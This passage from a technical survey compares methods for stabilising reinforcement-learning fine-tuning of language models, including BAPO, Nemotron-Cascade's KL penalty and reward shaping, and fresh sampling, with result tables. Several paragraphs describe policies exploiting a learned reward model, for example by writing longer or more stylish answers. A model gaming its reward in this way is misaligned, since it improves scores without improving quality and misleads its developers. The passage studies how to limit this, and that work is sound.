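PPO and GRPO also stop lowering the probability of some tokens, but at a fixed threshold. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, they ignore a token from a good response once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the behaviour policy, and a token from a bad response once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) adjust these limits for every update. They found that tokens from bad responses dominated GRPO's updates, partly because the model fails more often on hard questions and writes longer answers to them. The lower limit starts at 0.6 and the upper limit at 1.2. If tokens from good responses contribute less than 40% of the loss, the program raises the lower limit in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9, and the upper limit in steps of 0.05, up to 3.0.

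Suppose a good token has become twice as likely and a bad one 30% less likely. With the starting limits, training skips the good token and keeps making the bad one less likely. If the upper limit rises to 2.1 and the lower limit to 0.75, training makes the good token more likely and skips the bad one. Tapered REINFORCE reduces the weight of a whole response gradually, while BAPO either includes or skips each token.

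Xi and colleagues first changed each limit separately. Raising the upper limit improved results and slowed the fall in entropy. Relaxing the lower limit, which allowed more updates that made unlikely tokens even less likely, worsened results and made entropy fall faster.

| Training | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.9 | 59.0 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
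| GRPO | 69.2 | 59.2 | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| BAPO | 70.8 | 62.5 | 87.1 | 80.0 |

The largest lead over GRPO, 3.3 points, equals one more problem solved out of the 30 in each year's competition. The training curves are better evidence of stability. BAPO's rewards rose steadily with stale responses, and it was steadier than GRPO when different versions of the policy generated parts of the same response. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it adds several settings, which Xi and colleagues say they did not tune finely.

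### Stability with a learned reward

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, tested three measures to prevent early collapse in RLHF. It used GRPO with reward models of different sizes.

The first was a KL penalty against a frozen reference model. The second was to average the loss within each response before averaging across responses, which the team found restrained growth in response length. This gives every response the same influence, whereas averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives a 1,000-token response ten times the influence of a 100-token one.

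The third was reward shaping. The program standardises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and then applies the tanh function, which keeps every result between −1 and 1. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2, 3 and a mistaken 100, the shaped scores are about −0.54, −0.52, −0.50 and 0.94. Shaping limits the size of the error, but the overrated response still gets the highest score.

The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before the run collapsed. The first three runs trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and the last two trained an 8-billion-parameter policy.

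| Reward model | Measures | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty, token average | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | KL penalty, response average | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | KL penalty, response average, shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

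With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, changing the average and shaping the reward extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. All three of these runs used the KL penalty, so the table does not show how much it contributed, although Wang and colleagues say that adding it helped when training collapsed early. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and the scores were slightly higher.

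The style-adjusted scores suggest that longer training also gave the policy more time to exploit its reward. Adding shaping raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-adjusted score by 0.8, and AIME accuracy fell by 2 points. These changes are small and come from single runs, but Wang and colleagues also found that the smaller reward model encouraged longer answers, while response length was much more stable with the larger one. A stability measure can therefore prevent collapse while the policy improves mainly in style.

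The larger reward model seems to help with both problems because its scores are less noisy and harder to exploit. In a separate comparison that kept the policy the same, it led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smaller one. Its disadvantage is the computation needed to train it and score every response. Wang and colleagues recommend the three measures only when training shows signs of instability.

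### Going slower, stopping early or using only fresh samples

Asghari and colleagues compared the nudge with two simpler remedies. A lower learning rate delayed the drop in performance, and keeping a checkpoint from before the drop avoided its effects, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge. The update's KL penalty, which uses a moving anchor, was evidently not enough to keep training stable.

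Unlike the nudge, early stopping can also limit reward exploitation if developers choose the checkpoint using an independent measure of quality. But stopping early means losing whatever the policy could have learned from later labels.

Another option is to use each response for only one update. Hao and colleagues found that this kept the policy closer to its starting model and improved first-attempt accuracy. The benefit was less clear with several attempts. Given 16 attempts per problem, the policy trained this way solved 81.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 62.7% of the 2025 problems, while the policy that made two updates per batch solved 80.0% and 66.7%. The single-use policy had higher entropy during training, but this did not consistently lead to more varied correct solutions.

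Strict freshness takes a lot of time when generation is slow. For the same number of updates, a program that makes one update per batch has to generate twice as many responses as one that splits each batch into two updates. Strict freshness also cannot fix every problem, as the tanking showed.

Hao and colleagues combined fresh sampling with a baseline that averages rewards in proportion to response length. For a correct 100-token answer with a reward of 1 and an incorrect 300-token answer with a reward of 0, this baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The answers' weights become +0.75 and −0.25, which cancel exactly when summed over all the tokens. So this method also lowers the baseline when failures are longer, but by an amount that depends on the responses. When this method and ordinary GRPO both used only fresh responses, their accuracy at the first attempt was nearly the same. With 16 attempts,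 the model trained with the new baseline solved 85.3% of the 2025 AIME problems, against 81.3% for GRPO.

### What each remedy costs

None of these studies compares all the remedies on the same policy and reward model. The table combines their results with the earlier evidence on reward exploitation. The entries for exploitation are partly inferred, because the studies of tapered REINFORCE, BAPO and strictly fresh samples used checkable answers.

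| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Effect on reward exploitation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative nudge | Stopped tanking with simulated preferences | None expected | Weaker lessons from bad responses, and possibly less diversity |
| Tapered REINFORCE | Stopped it on stale mathematics data | None expected | Stored probabilities, and little learning from long bad responses |
| BAPO | Made training on stale mathematics data more stable | None expected | Several extra settings |
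| KL penalty | Often helps, but depends on the anchor | Sometimes limits it | Slower gains in reward, and computation for the anchor |
| Averaging within each response | Delayed it | May limit exploitation through length | Less influence for each token of a long response |
| Reward shaping | Delayed it | Limits extreme scores but does not correct them | Less information about large differences in quality |
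| Larger reward model | Stable without the other measures | Reduces it | More computation for training and scoring |
| Lower learning rate | Delays it | May only delay it | Lower win rate for the same number of labels |
| Early stopping | Avoids its effects | Limits it if the check is independent | Later gains, and the cost of the checks |
| Strictly fresh samples | Remove one cause | None expected | More generation for each update |
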